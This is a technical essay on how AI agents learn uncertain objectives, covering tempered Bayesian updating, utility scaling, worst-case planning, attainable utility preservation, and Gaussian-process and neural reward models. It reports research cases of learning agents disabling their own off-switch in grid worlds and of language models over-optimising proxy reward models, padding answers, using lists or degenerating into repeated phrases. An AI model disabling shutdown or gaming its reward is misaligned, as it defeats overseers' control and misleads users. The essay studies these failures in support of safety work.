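Two earlier examples show what tempering does for a learner of objectives. In one, the observation model is wrong. The traveller prefers confident wrong answers, and "what she approves" overtakes "accuracy" even though the prior favours "accuracy" by 1,000 bits. In the other, her answers are sound, and the evidence that she cares about actual emissions has to overcome a prior that favours the emissions figure on the booking screen by 100 bits.

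| Method | Comparisons until approval overtakes accuracy | Comparisons until actual emissions overtake the screen figure |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule (η = 1) | 1,600 | 39,000 |
| η = 0.5 | 3,200 | 79,000 |
| η = 0.1 | 16,000 | 390,000 |
| Coarsening, α = 1,000 | Never | Never |
| Coarsening, α = 80,000 | 1,600 | 78,000 |

At η = 0.1, both changes take ten times as long. Tempering slows the growth of false confidence, but it doesn't correct the observation model, since approval still predicts her choices better than accuracy does. Tempering also delays the correct conclusion by the same factor.

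Slower updating does give the assistant longer to notice that it is unsure and ask. The odds between approval and accuracy stay within 100 to one for about 21 comparisons under Bayes' rule and about 210 at η = 0.1.

Coarsening with α = 1,000 prevents the wrong conclusion in the first case, because approval can gain at most about 630 of the 1,000 bits it needs. In the second case, however, the same α lets actual emissions gain at most about 2.5 of the 100 bits they need, so the assistant would pursue the figure on the screen forever. The true objective can overtake in the second case only if α is about 39,000 or more, and approval then overtakes in the first case after fewer than 1,700 comparisons.

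SafeBayes would keep η at or near 1 for the biased judge. Approval loses about 0.63 bits less per comparison than accuracy, so the sooner the posterior moves to approval, the smaller the total loss. Over 16,000 comparisons, a learner at η = 1 loses about 1,000 bits before it switches, and one at η = 0.1 loses about 10,000. SafeBayes lowers the learning rate when the posterior stays spread over hypotheses that disagree about the data, as in the regression experiment, but here nearly all the weight is on approval after the switch, and approval fits every answer the traveller gives.

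## Choosing actions when many objectives remain possible

An agent usually has to act while several objectives are still probable. The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the action's values under all the objectives, each weighted by the objective's probability. This sum makes sense only if all the objectives use the same units of value, and a person's choices don't reveal those units.

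### The need for a common scale

Suppose the travel assistant thinks it equally likely that the traveller wants comfort or low emissions. A flight scores 1 for comfort and 0 for low emissions, an overnight coach scores 0 and 1, and a diesel train scores 0.6 on both. The train has the highest expected utility, at 0.6 against 0.5 for each of the others. Now multiply every low-emissions score by ten. A traveller who wants low emissions and always picks her best option would choose as before, but the expected utilities become 0.5 for the flight, 5 for the coach and 3.3 for the train, so the assistant books the coach. The train has the highest expected utility only when the multiplier is between two-thirds and one and a half.

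A person's mistakes don't determine the scale of her values. Boltzmann rationality predicts the same behaviour if her values are ten times as large and her reliability is a tenth as high. Designers can set the scale by assuming a fixed reliability, but then the assistant interprets consistent choices as strong feelings. It would infer that someone who orders the same sandwich every day cares about it intensely.

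Another option is to rescale every objective so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. The decision then depends on outcomes that nobody would choose. Suppose the list also includes a chartered jet that scores 0.9 for comfort and −9 for emissions. The rescaled emissions scores of the flight, coach and train are 0.9, 1 and 0.96. Adding the jet makes the flight win, with 0.95 against 0.78 for the train.

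A universal prior contains each objective at every computable scale, with less weight on multipliers that take longer to write down. Multiplying an objective by ten might add 8 bits to its program, which cuts its weight by a factor of 256. But multiplying it by 10^100 might add only 25 bits, which cuts its weight by a factor of about 33 million while making its values 10^100 times as large. The largest multipliers therefore dominate the weighted total, and there is no limit to how large they can be.

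### Unbounded utilities

Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) proves a related result for an agent that knows its utility function but not its environment. The agent and the environment take turns, and utility depends on the agent's entire infinite sequence of perceptions. The theorem assumes that the prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, and that a program can calculate a positive lower bound on each of these probabilities. It also assumes that utility is "computably unbounded", meaning that for any number m, a program can recognise some finite string of perceptions that guarantees a utility above m whatever follows. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below, expected utility is always undefined.

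The proof uses a function B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs prints. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that prints a number m, there is an environment that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far, then finds a string of perceptions worth at least m and shows it to the agent regardless of what the agent does. The probabilities of these environments have computable lower bounds, but the utilities grow as fast as B. Infinitely many environments therefore add at least 1 each to the expected utility, and the sum doesn't converge. Experience can't rule these environments out, because they all match the agent's past exactly.

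De Blanc considers the assumption that utility depends on perceptions perhaps his most questionable, because it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families instead of the families themselves. A similar problem should arise for a prior over objectives, even if the agent knows the world perfectly and its objectives concern the world. For an outcome that the traveller has never compared with any other, the prior includes, for every whole number n, one objective that assigns it the value n and another that assigns it −n. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so the positive and negative parts of the expected value both diverge. This extension is an inference from the theorem, not a published result.

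Restricting every utility to the range from 0 to 1 keeps all the totals finite, but it rules out some preferences. Suppose an objective scores saving n lives as n / (n + 1,000), which never reaches 1. An agent with this objective would rather save a million people for certain than take a 99.8 per cent chance of saving a billion and otherwise save nobody. The hypothesis class excludes the objective of someone who counts every life equally, without limit, although the broad prior was meant to prevent such omissions. The restriction also doesn't settle the relative scale of two objectives, as the chartered jet example shows.

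### When opposite objectives cancel

When behaviour can't distinguish an objective from its exact negative, the two may nearly cancel, and unlikely objectives can then determine what the agent does. Suppose the assistant assigns 45 per cent probability to an objective, 45 per cent to its negative, and 10 per cent to the hypothesis that the traveller wants as few emails as possible. The assistant will book whichever trip generates the fewest emails, although it is 90 per cent sure that emails don't matter.

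Indifference of this kind can lead to poor outcomes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example in which a designer could write down her preferences if she had enough time but doesn't yet know which program would express them. The paper calls this specification uncertainty. Her world is a grid of 48 by 48 cells, and she wants to be near one cell and far from another, either of which could be anywhere. Given her uncertainty, every cell has an expected reward of zero, so any path unrelated to her preferences does too.

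However, people have already improved the world, so it starts fairly near the good cell rather than in a random one, and without an agent it moves a step closer 80 per cent of the time. Leaving it alone is worth about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from later improvement. An agent that judged cells only by their average reward would see no loss in moving away from the starting cell. To avoid this, its prior must link what people want to the state of the world they have shaped. Weighting utility functions by program length doesn't provide that link, although a prior over joint programs could, if the programs simulate how people shaped the world.

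Marklund and colleagues use the two values to define degrees of catastrophe. A performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η × (value of an unrelated path) + (1 − η) × (value without the agent)

In the grid, an agent that achieves 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic, because it has undone half the benefit of the existing state and its expected improvement. The probabilities here are the designer's, because the agent's own prior is part of the system she is evaluating and so can't also be the standard for judging it.

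They use Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks, to argue that an unrelated path should be called "catastrophic". A very short program can fill a billion cells with random blocks or with air, but neither result contains the city the player wanted. They argue informally that this holds in all common programming languages, but concede that someone could construct a language in which the ideal city is the simplest state.

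### Planning for the worst plausible objective

A designer who writes down a reward function usually has particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat what she writes as evidence about what she meant. They assume that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Two true rewards that would favour the same behaviour in training are therefore about equally supported, even if they disagree about everything else.

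"Inverse Reward Design" describes an experiment with a simulated robot that has to reach a target, preferably over dirt instead of grass. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, which the designer had forgotten. Any reward for lava produces the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the robot remains uncertain about lava's reward.

Maximising expected utility would make no use of this uncertainty, because it amounts to planning with the average of the possible rewards. If the average reward for lava is neutral, the robot walks through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of reward functions from the posterior, gave each cell the lowest reward it received from any of them, and had the robot find the best path under those rewards. This robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally.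 It also did better in a version with two sensors whose readings were consistent in training but conflicted on lava, with one indicating the target and the other indicating grass.

In a harder test, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numerical readings for each cell. It still avoided lava when the written reward was a simple function of those readings. All the methods did poorly when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target. All the tests were simulations on small maps.

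Worst-case planning can also depend on where each objective's scale has its zero. On the original travel scores, it picks the train, whose lowest score is 0.6, and multiplying the emissions scores by ten doesn't change that. Subtracting 5 from every emissions score doesn't change anyone's preferences either, but the lowest scores become −5 for the flight, −4 for the coach and −4.4 for the train, so the planner picks the coach. To avoid this, the planner needs a reference point that is worth the same under every objective. If that point is the starting state, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure of the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by using the average conditions seen in training, and they suspect this was because the test maps resembled the training map.

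The method assumes that the prior gives weight to something close to the true reward, and that the designer's errors are random rather than systematic. It also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold. Under a universal prior, taking the worst case over the whole class would be useless, since for every action there is some computable objective that gives it the lowest possible score. Sampling avoids this by leaving out most of the unlikely objectives. With 100 samples, an objective with a posterior weight of 1 per cent has a 63 per cent chance of appearing, and one with a weight of one in a million almost never does. The true objective might therefore be left out if its description is long.

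Quantilisation picks at random among the best-scoring actions. It doesn't consider the worst case, but it needs a single score for each action, so it has to put the possible objectives on a common scale.

### Keeping options open

An agent that doesn't know the right objective can at least try not to make it unachievable. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, developed a method called attainable utility preservation. The agent has a main reward R and a set of auxiliary objectives, and it maximises

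R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could still do on the i-th auxiliary objective after taking action a, or after doing nothing, in state s. The penalty therefore grows with any change in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Turner divides by the total because the scale of the auxiliary values is arbitrary.

The correct objective doesn't have to be in the auxiliary set. Turner drew the auxiliary objectives at random, giving each state a value between 0 and 1, and five were enough. This works because the same accidents interfere with many goals. A broken machine, for instance, obstructs every goal that involves it.

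Turner tested the method in five small grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate into a corner it couldn't be moved out of, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. The full method avoided all three and passed the other two tests, which checked whether it would undo its own good work or interfere with other people. A version that penalised only losses of ability disabled the off-switch, because avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce the agent's abilities. Turner reports that the method also works in larger environments based on the Game of Life.

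The strength of the penalty, λ, has to be set correctly. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and leaves the agent unable to pursue anything else, so the agent incurs the full penalty λ. The reward for the goal is 1, so finishing is worth 1 − λ, and the agent never finishes if λ is above 1.

A travel assistant with this rule would prefer refundable tickets without knowing where the traveller wants to go. But the rule never penalises doing nothing, even when waiting also removes options because cheap seats are selling out.

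### What the distribution should contain

An agent's caution and its questions both depend on which objectives remain in its distribution. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study an agent that learns two conflicting reward functions. For example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. The conflict means that at least one learning method made a bad assumption, so multiplying the likelihoods, as Bayes' rule requires, is likely to give a meaningless answer. They would rather the agent retreat to a broader distribution, and they list four properties that distribution should have.

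When two reward functions conflict, the distribution over objectives should include every way of taking each feature's weight from one or the other, since each function may be wrong about different features. It should also include the trade-offs in between. Suppose an assistant can book Alice a flight that costs $1 and takes nine hours, $2 and five hours, $6 and two hours, or $9 and one hour. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but her past choices favour the cheapest. If the assistant averages the two reward functions, it gives a dollar and an hour equal weight and books the $2 flight. But if an hour matters twice as much to her as a dollar, the $6 flight is best. An assistant that considers all these trade-offs has a reason to ask her how much she would pay to save an hour.

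Third, where both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the distribution should lead to it too. Fourth, the behaviours that the two sources favour should have about equal weight. No method that Krasheninnikov and colleagues examined fully satisfies all four properties.

| Method | Keeps behaviour that both sources favour | Covers every mixture of weights | Covers trade-offs in between | Balances the two behaviours |
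|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | If the behaviours are identical | No | No | No |
| Assume random noise around the truth | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| MIRD | Yes, even if they agree only in part | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Only if every mixture agrees | Yes | Yes | Yes |

MIRD, their own method, simulates a group of agents, some following one reward function and some the other, and then finds a single reward function that would explain the group's behaviour. Following any reward MIRD produces is never worse for the person than following the worse of the two originals. MIRD-IF applies the same procedure to every mixture of the original weights.

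A cooking simulation shows why these properties conflict. An agent has flour that it can turn into pasta, or into dough for cake or toast. It has two sources of information about what a person wants. One strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours toast, and both mildly favour pasta. If the sources are right that she wants cake or toast, the agent should make dough. If both exaggerate, she might want only pasta, and the agent should leave the flour alone. Agents with distributions that covered every mixture kept the flour, whereas MIRD suited the case where the sources are right. The agents used a variant of Turner's penalty that lets them begin a plan and pause before an irreversible step. In a related test, agents using MIRD and MIRD-IF occasionally did nothing even when making dough was safe.

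### Asking, and priors that discourage it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that three of their four properties would help an agent learn by asking. Neither team tested this. An agent also can't ask everything before it acts. For example, a household robot shouldn't have to learn how to paint the walls before it bakes a cake.

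The assistant also needs a common scale to decide whether to ask. On the original travel scores, learning whether the traveller wants comfort or low emissions raises the expected utility from 0.6 to 1. If interrupting her lowers utility by 0.3 under either objective, the assistant asks. If all utilities under the emissions objective are multiplied by ten, including the loss from interrupting her, her answer raises the expected utility only from 5 to 5.5, while the average loss is 1.65, so the assistant books the coach without asking. Turner also models a person who reveals her objective later. In his model, the agent should maximise its expected performance over the plausible objectives until then, so its choice also depends on how those objectives are scaled.

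A confident prior can remove an agent's incentive to explore. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, study an agent that learns which actions bring reward. It weighs its own uncertainty when choosing actions, so it explores those it knows little about and exploits those it knows well. With sufficiently expressive priors, its losses while learning are close to the smallest possible. But Ma and Lee also prove that, for some choice between two options and some confidently wrong prior, the agent is very likely to choose the worse option an unlimited number of times. Its initial uncertainty is so low that it has almost no reason to explore.

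Their theorem concerns rewards the agent can observe, not inferring a person's objective. But a universal prior can assign just as high a probability to a false objective, as when it initially treats the emissions figure on the booking screen as a far more probable objective than actual emissions.

### Paralysis and overconfidence

A cautious agent misses opportunities, while an overconfident one can destroy what people already have, and the grid example allows a rough comparison of these losses. Rewards never exceed 1, and each step counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, so no path is worth more than 10. Leaving the world alone is worth 7.8. A perfect agent could therefore add at most 2.2, while one that ignores the designer's preferences loses 7.8 on average. If those were the only two possibilities, the designer should deploy the agent only if she is at least 78 per cent sure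 that it is the perfect one.

Marklund and colleagues chose the numbers in their example for concreteness, and in other situations acting is better. Suppose the traveller is stranded, the last train leaves in ten minutes, and doing nothing is worth 1 on the same scale. Perfect help could add 9, while an unrelated action would lose 1, so acting is worthwhile if the assistant is more than 10 per cent sure of what she wants. The right amount of caution depends on how well she would do without help, which a prior over utility functions alone doesn't specify.

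## Gaussian-process and deep reward models as approximations

No program can compute a universal prior, so an agent meant to ask when it is unsure needs a prior it can update. Researchers have mostly used two substitutes, Gaussian processes and neural networks. A Gaussian process spreads probability over smooth functions and gives a measure of uncertainty for each option. A neural network can represent far more complicated objectives, but ordinary training returns a single function with no measure of uncertainty.

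### A Gaussian process over reward functions

A Gaussian process treats the unknown values of any list of options as one draw from a joint normal distribution, usually with mean zero. Its kernel, k(x, x′), sets how strongly the values of options x and x′ vary together. A common kernel for a single feature is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

where ℓ is the length scale. If x is a train's departure time, trains that leave within much less than ℓ of each other have nearly the same value, and the values of trains several ℓ apart are almost independent.

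People find it hard to put numbers on options, so Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, gave the Gaussian process an observation model for comparisons. They assume that a person judges each option's value with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The difference between two judgements then has an error of √2·σ, and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((f(a) − f(b)) / (√2·σ))

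where f is the value function and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

With this likelihood the posterior is no longer exactly normal. Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable values f̂ of the compared options and fits a normal distribution with the same curvature at that point. For a new option x, the approximation gives

mean(x) = kₓᵀ K⁻¹ f̂

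variance(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + W⁻¹)⁻¹ kₓ

K contains the kernel values between the compared options, kₓ contains those between x and the compared options, and W measures how tightly the answers constrain the values. If x is unlike everything the person has compared, kₓ is close to zero, so the mean returns to near zero and the variance to near its starting value.

### Two answers about departure times

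Suppose the traveller has told her assistant that she prefers the ten o'clock train to both the eight o'clock and the noon trains. Her comparisons depend only on differences in value, so the assistant can fix the value of the ten o'clock train at 0. Let σ be 0.5, so that she picks a train worth 0.5 more than the alternative about 76 per cent of the time.

By symmetry, the eight o'clock and noon trains have the same estimated value, −d. With a length scale of two hours, d solves

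d = 0.400 × φ(d / 0.707) / (0.707 × Φ(d / 0.707))

where φ is the standard normal density. The number 0.400 comes from the kernel, and the rest is the pull of one answer. The solution is d ≈ 0.31. With a length scale of six hours, the number in front falls to 0.011 and d to about 0.012. The table gives the estimates for other trains, each with its standard deviation.

| Departure | Value if ℓ is 2 hours | Value if ℓ is 6 hours |
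|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 0 by definition | 0 by definition |
| 12:00 | −0.31 ± 0.60 | −0.01 ± 0.29 |
| 14:00 | −0.35 ± 0.90 | −0.04 ± 0.55 |
| 16:00 | −0.09 ± 0.99 | −0.07 ± 0.74 |
| 20:00 | 0.00 ± 1.00 | −0.08 ± 0.95 |

Under both length scales, the uncertainty grows with distance from ten o'clock. With the short scale, the assistant learns that noon is worse than ten but nothing about the evening. An assistant that maximised the mean would rate the eight o'clock evening train as highly as the ten o'clock train, which she chose twice. If it subtracted one standard deviation from each mean, it would stay with the ten o'clock train. The size of the deviation also shows where a question would be useful.

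The length scale works as a simplicity assumption. Under the long scale, a value that peaks at ten and falls on both sides within two hours is a wiggly, improbable function, so the assistant attributes most of her two answers to error. She would have to answer each question about 36 times, with independent errors, before the assistant reached the estimate it reaches after one round under the short scale. Chu and Ghahramani choose the length scale that maximises the probability of the observed answers. That probability is here about 22 per cent under the short scale and 23 per cent under the long one, so two answers aren't enough to choose between them.

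The variance depends on the answers only through W, so it mostly measures whether the assistant has asked about similar trains, not whether she judged them well. If she reliably prefers confident wrong answers, more comparisons will shrink the variance around the wrong value.

### Early experiments with hand-picked features

*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) applied the idea to demonstrations. Most earlier methods described a reward as a weighted sum of features, but this one let it be any smooth function of them. The method learned a separate kernel weight for each feature from the data, so that irrelevant features dropped out. It modelled the demonstrator with a version of Boltzmann rationality.

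One test used a grid of 32 by 32 cells scattered with coloured objects. A cell had a positive reward if it was within three cells of one colour and two cells of another, a negative reward if it met only the first condition, and zero reward otherwise. No weighted sum of the distances reproduces that rule. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the Gaussian process learned rewards that produced behaviour as good as the true reward did. This held as the number of colours rose from two to twelve.

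Another test simulated a motorway on which the driver should go as fast as possible but slow down near police vehicles. With a few synthetic demonstrations and discrete features, the Gaussian process did modestly better than its rivals on the original road and much better on new ones. This suggests that it had found the right features, while its rivals had found substitutes that happened to work on the original road. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for weighted sums. Their algorithm used only the posterior mean, but they suggested that a later version could avoid states whose reward was uncertain or ask the demonstrator about them.

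Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, did use the uncertainty, to choose questions. Their robot picks the pair of movements with the largest value of

(uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the reward function)

A high score means that the robot can't predict the answer but expects the person to find it easy. Comparing a movement with itself scores zero, because even someone who knew the reward would answer at random.

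Ten people taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf with eight targets. The robot controlled only the speed and angle of its shot, and each person privately gave the targets scores from 2 to 9. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random questions used to test the results.

| Method | Test answers predicted | Rating of the robot's best shot (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
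| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum of speed and angle, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The test covered only 50 answers, so the gap in prediction is six answers, 37 correct against 31. The ratings are stronger evidence. A weighted sum of speed and angle always has its maximum at an extreme of the robot's range, so the robot could never prefer a target in the middle. Many of the players wanted something its hypothesis class didn't include, and choosing better questions couldn't fix that. In simulations where the true reward was a weighted sum, the method limited to weighted sums learned faster, and the Gaussian process caught up.

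### Cubic cost and many features

Both methods depended on features that people had chosen. The main calculation in Chu and Ghahramani's method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of distinct options compared, so ten times as many options take a thousand times as long. Levine and colleagues reduced the computation by representing the reward by its values at a small set of points and inferring its values elsewhere.

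A more basic problem is that the learner estimates an option's reward from nearby options, which are scarce when many features matter. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1 and the length scale is 0.5. At the average squared distance between two random options, the kernel gives a correlation of about 0.5 with two features, 0.001 with 20, and 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ with 100. With many features, almost every new option is therefore far from all the data, and its estimate is just the prior. Minimax rates also imply that a learner assuming only smoothness learns very slowly in many dimensions. Bıyık and colleagues add that using a whole movement as the input, instead of a few summaries of it, is often unrealistic for the same reason.

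*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the framework to people who can't tell similar options apart and to several conflicting utilities. For text, neural networks are the usual tool.

### The prior inside a neural network

Developers turn a pretrained language model into a reward model by replacing its output layer with one that returns a single score, r. They then train it on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring a to b is a smooth S-shaped function of r(a) − r(b), much like Φ in the Gaussian-process model.

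Such a network has a prior in an informal sense, though nobody writes it down. Designers start training from random weights, and a distribution over weights gives a distribution over functions. That distribution is far from uniform. Take a single unit with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. If each weight is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, all seven are negative with probability 1 in 128, and the unit then outputs 0 for every input. A uniform distribution over the 2¹²⁸ possible functions of those inputs would give this function a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

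Larger networks have a similar bias. In 2019 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis drew random weights for small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and found that functions with easily compressed output tables came up far more often than complex ones. Chris Mingard and colleagues reported in 2021 that ordinary training reaches particular functions roughly as often as Bayesian updating from the distribution at initialization would. This bias resembles a universal prior's preference for short programs, but the results concern small classification tasks, not networks trained on human comparisons.

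Pretraining probably matters more to a reward model than random initialisation, and one experiment isolates its effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, giving 25 per task and size. These 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons from the training distribution. For the largest models on a summarisation task, accuracy averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

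Among 16 new summaries, however, two models with different pretraining seeds gave the highest score to different ones more than half the time. The human comparisons had not determined the reward function outside familiar cases, so the pretraining seed partly determined the rewards there. The seed's role resembles that of the reference machine in a universal prior, except that designers can train models with several seeds and see how much the choice matters.

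### Over-optimisation

The gaps matter once a system searches for high scores. Leo Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2023 by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people and training smaller proxy models on its judgements. As a language model optimises a proxy, the proxy's score keeps rising, while the gold score rises for a time and then falls. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an answer about companies that give back to the community degenerates into repeating "and quality". The proxy scores the answer 7.1, and the gold model scores it −0.9.

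The simplest defence is an ensemble, in which designers train several reward models and become cautious where the models disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested groups of five models that differed only in the random seed of their reward training. It combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The gold model had seven billion parameters, and the proxies had between seven million and 1.3 billion. Since human annotators often disagree, the paper also repeated the tests with a quarter of the training labels flipped.

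One test used best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers (up to 12,500 here) and keeps the one with the highest score. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but plain averaging did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also took a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

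The labels in these tests came from a simulated judge whose only errors were random flips. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons for two of their three tasks, and found that ensembles helped but did not solve the problem. In best-of-n tests on summaries, when a single reward model made the selection, a larger model preferred the selected summary to the original system's 85.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.3 per cent for an ensemble of five reward models that shared their pretraining, and 90 per cent for five that were pretrained separately.

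Some failures persisted even when the ensemble members were pretrained separately, because every member rewarded the same habits. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about half. In summarisation, the summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source. A summariser trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers.

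The biases toward length and lists may have different causes. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, so the models exaggerated a real tendency in the data. But about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, so the bias toward lists probably came from something else the models shared, such as their architecture or the kind of text they were trained on. Wider human data might correct that bias, but retraining with a new seed evidently doesn't.

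Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. A Gaussian process with the kernel above is instead constructed so that its uncertainty rises with distance from the data. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend studying methods that explicitly represent this distance, and cite Chu and Ghahramani as an example.

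### When the members share an error

Suppose J reward models each have an error of variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

which never falls below ρσ² however many models the designers add. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set this beside the expected disagreement among the models, which is σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J. They also bound how far the best of K answers is overrated on average. If the errors are normally distributed and the models have no constant bias, the limit is √(2v × ln K), where v is the variance of the average's error. The table takes σ as 1.

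| Reward models | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement | Limit for the best of 16 | Limit for the best of 12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | None | 2.35 | 4.34 |
| Five, ρ = 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.94 |
| Five, ρ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.82 | 3.36 |
| Five, ρ = 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 2.26 | 4.17 |

As the errors become more alike, the average gets worse and the disagreement that should warn of it disappears. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can find a shared error, because adding any function h to the true quality of every answer and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores the same. The designers need an outside check, but an imperfect one adds noise that looks exactly like a shared error. Using two checks with independent errors removes that problem. The checks are most credible if they work differently, as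 an exact verifier and a separate judge do. For the travel assistant, these could be the published timetable and a second traveller.

Disagreement within an ensemble can also be a poor guide to which questions to ask. In 2022 Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that, for language reward models, choosing comparisons by ensemble uncertainty did no better than choosing them at random, and that the uncertainty was only weakly related to error. Bıyık and colleagues' gains came from problems with only two to four features, where distance from the data is probably a better guide to where the learner lacks information.

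### Bayesian layers and Laplace approximations

Training five models takes five times as much compute, so researchers also estimate uncertainty with a single model. A Bayesian last layer freezes the network up to its final layer and treats that layer as a weighted sum of the network's features φ(x). The weights get a normal posterior with covariance S, and the variance of the reward is φ(x)ᵀ S φ(x). This takes little compute, but it captures only uncertainty about how to weight the existing features. If none of them tracks emissions, the assistant can't account for the possibility that emissions matter.

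Evidence is mixed on ensembles that need less computation than fully separate models. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which ensembles that varied only the last layer brought limited improvement, while those that varied a modest set of weights throughout the network did about as well as fully separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) also favours varying weights throughout the network in its literature summary. But *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three final layers reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models, with one pass through the training data instead of three.

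Yang and colleagues instead apply the Laplace approximation from the departure-time example to network weights. They train a reward model in the usual way using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. Then they place a normal distribution around the learned correction, with a spread set by how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move. To a linear approximation, the variance of the reward for input x is

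g(x)ᵀ Σ g(x)

where g(x) records how the score changes with each weight and Σ is the covariance of the weights. The same expression with two different inputs, g(x)ᵀ Σ g(x′), gives their covariance. The approximation is therefore a Gaussian process whose kernel comes from the trained network instead of a formula about distance.

They tested it with a gold model of seven billion parameters and a proxy of 70 million, drawing 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. With the plain proxy, the gold score eventually fell as n grew. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance from each score helped considerably. The penalties grew with n, as expected if heavy search leads to unfamiliar answers. But the method explores only small changes around one trained network. If that network has learned to reward length, nearby versions probably do too.

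Work in 2025 and 2026 has continued to penalise uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from the reward in best-of-n sampling. This works as long as the estimate is small for typical answers and large for atypical ones. A neatly formatted list is a typical answer, so the method may not penalise it. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a distribution over rewards from a few examples supplied during use. Such a system could adapt to one traveller without retraining, although its inferences from so few examples must depend heavily on its earlier training.

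Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors either, since Afrin and Shihab cite 2025 studies that found correlated failures across large model families. The ensemble experiments used reward models of at most three billion parameters, small for 2026, so their percentages may not carry over to current systems, but Afrin and Shihab's result about shared errors holds at any model size.

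### How much of the case for breadth carries over

A universal prior includes every computable objective. A Gaussian process with the kernel above gives some probability to functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function of its features. But if the features are price and comfort, two trips that differ only in emissions have the same value under every such function. The Gaussian process therefore cannot represent the objective of the traveller who avoids flying, just as the assistant with two candidate objectives could not.

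A Gaussian-process prior also measures simplicity differently from a universal prior. A short program can describe Russell's example of paperclips that are worth more at weekends, but a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the distance between dates has to learn the value of each weekend separately. A designer can add a kernel that repeats every seven days, but has to think of the weekly pattern first.

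A network that takes the full description of a trip as input can in principle represent both the emissions motive and the weekend rule. But ordinary training selects only one of the functions the network can represent and treats it as certain.

| Approximation | What it can't consider | What it treats as simple | Uncertainty far from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Anything its features don't record | Smooth functions of the features | Large by construction |
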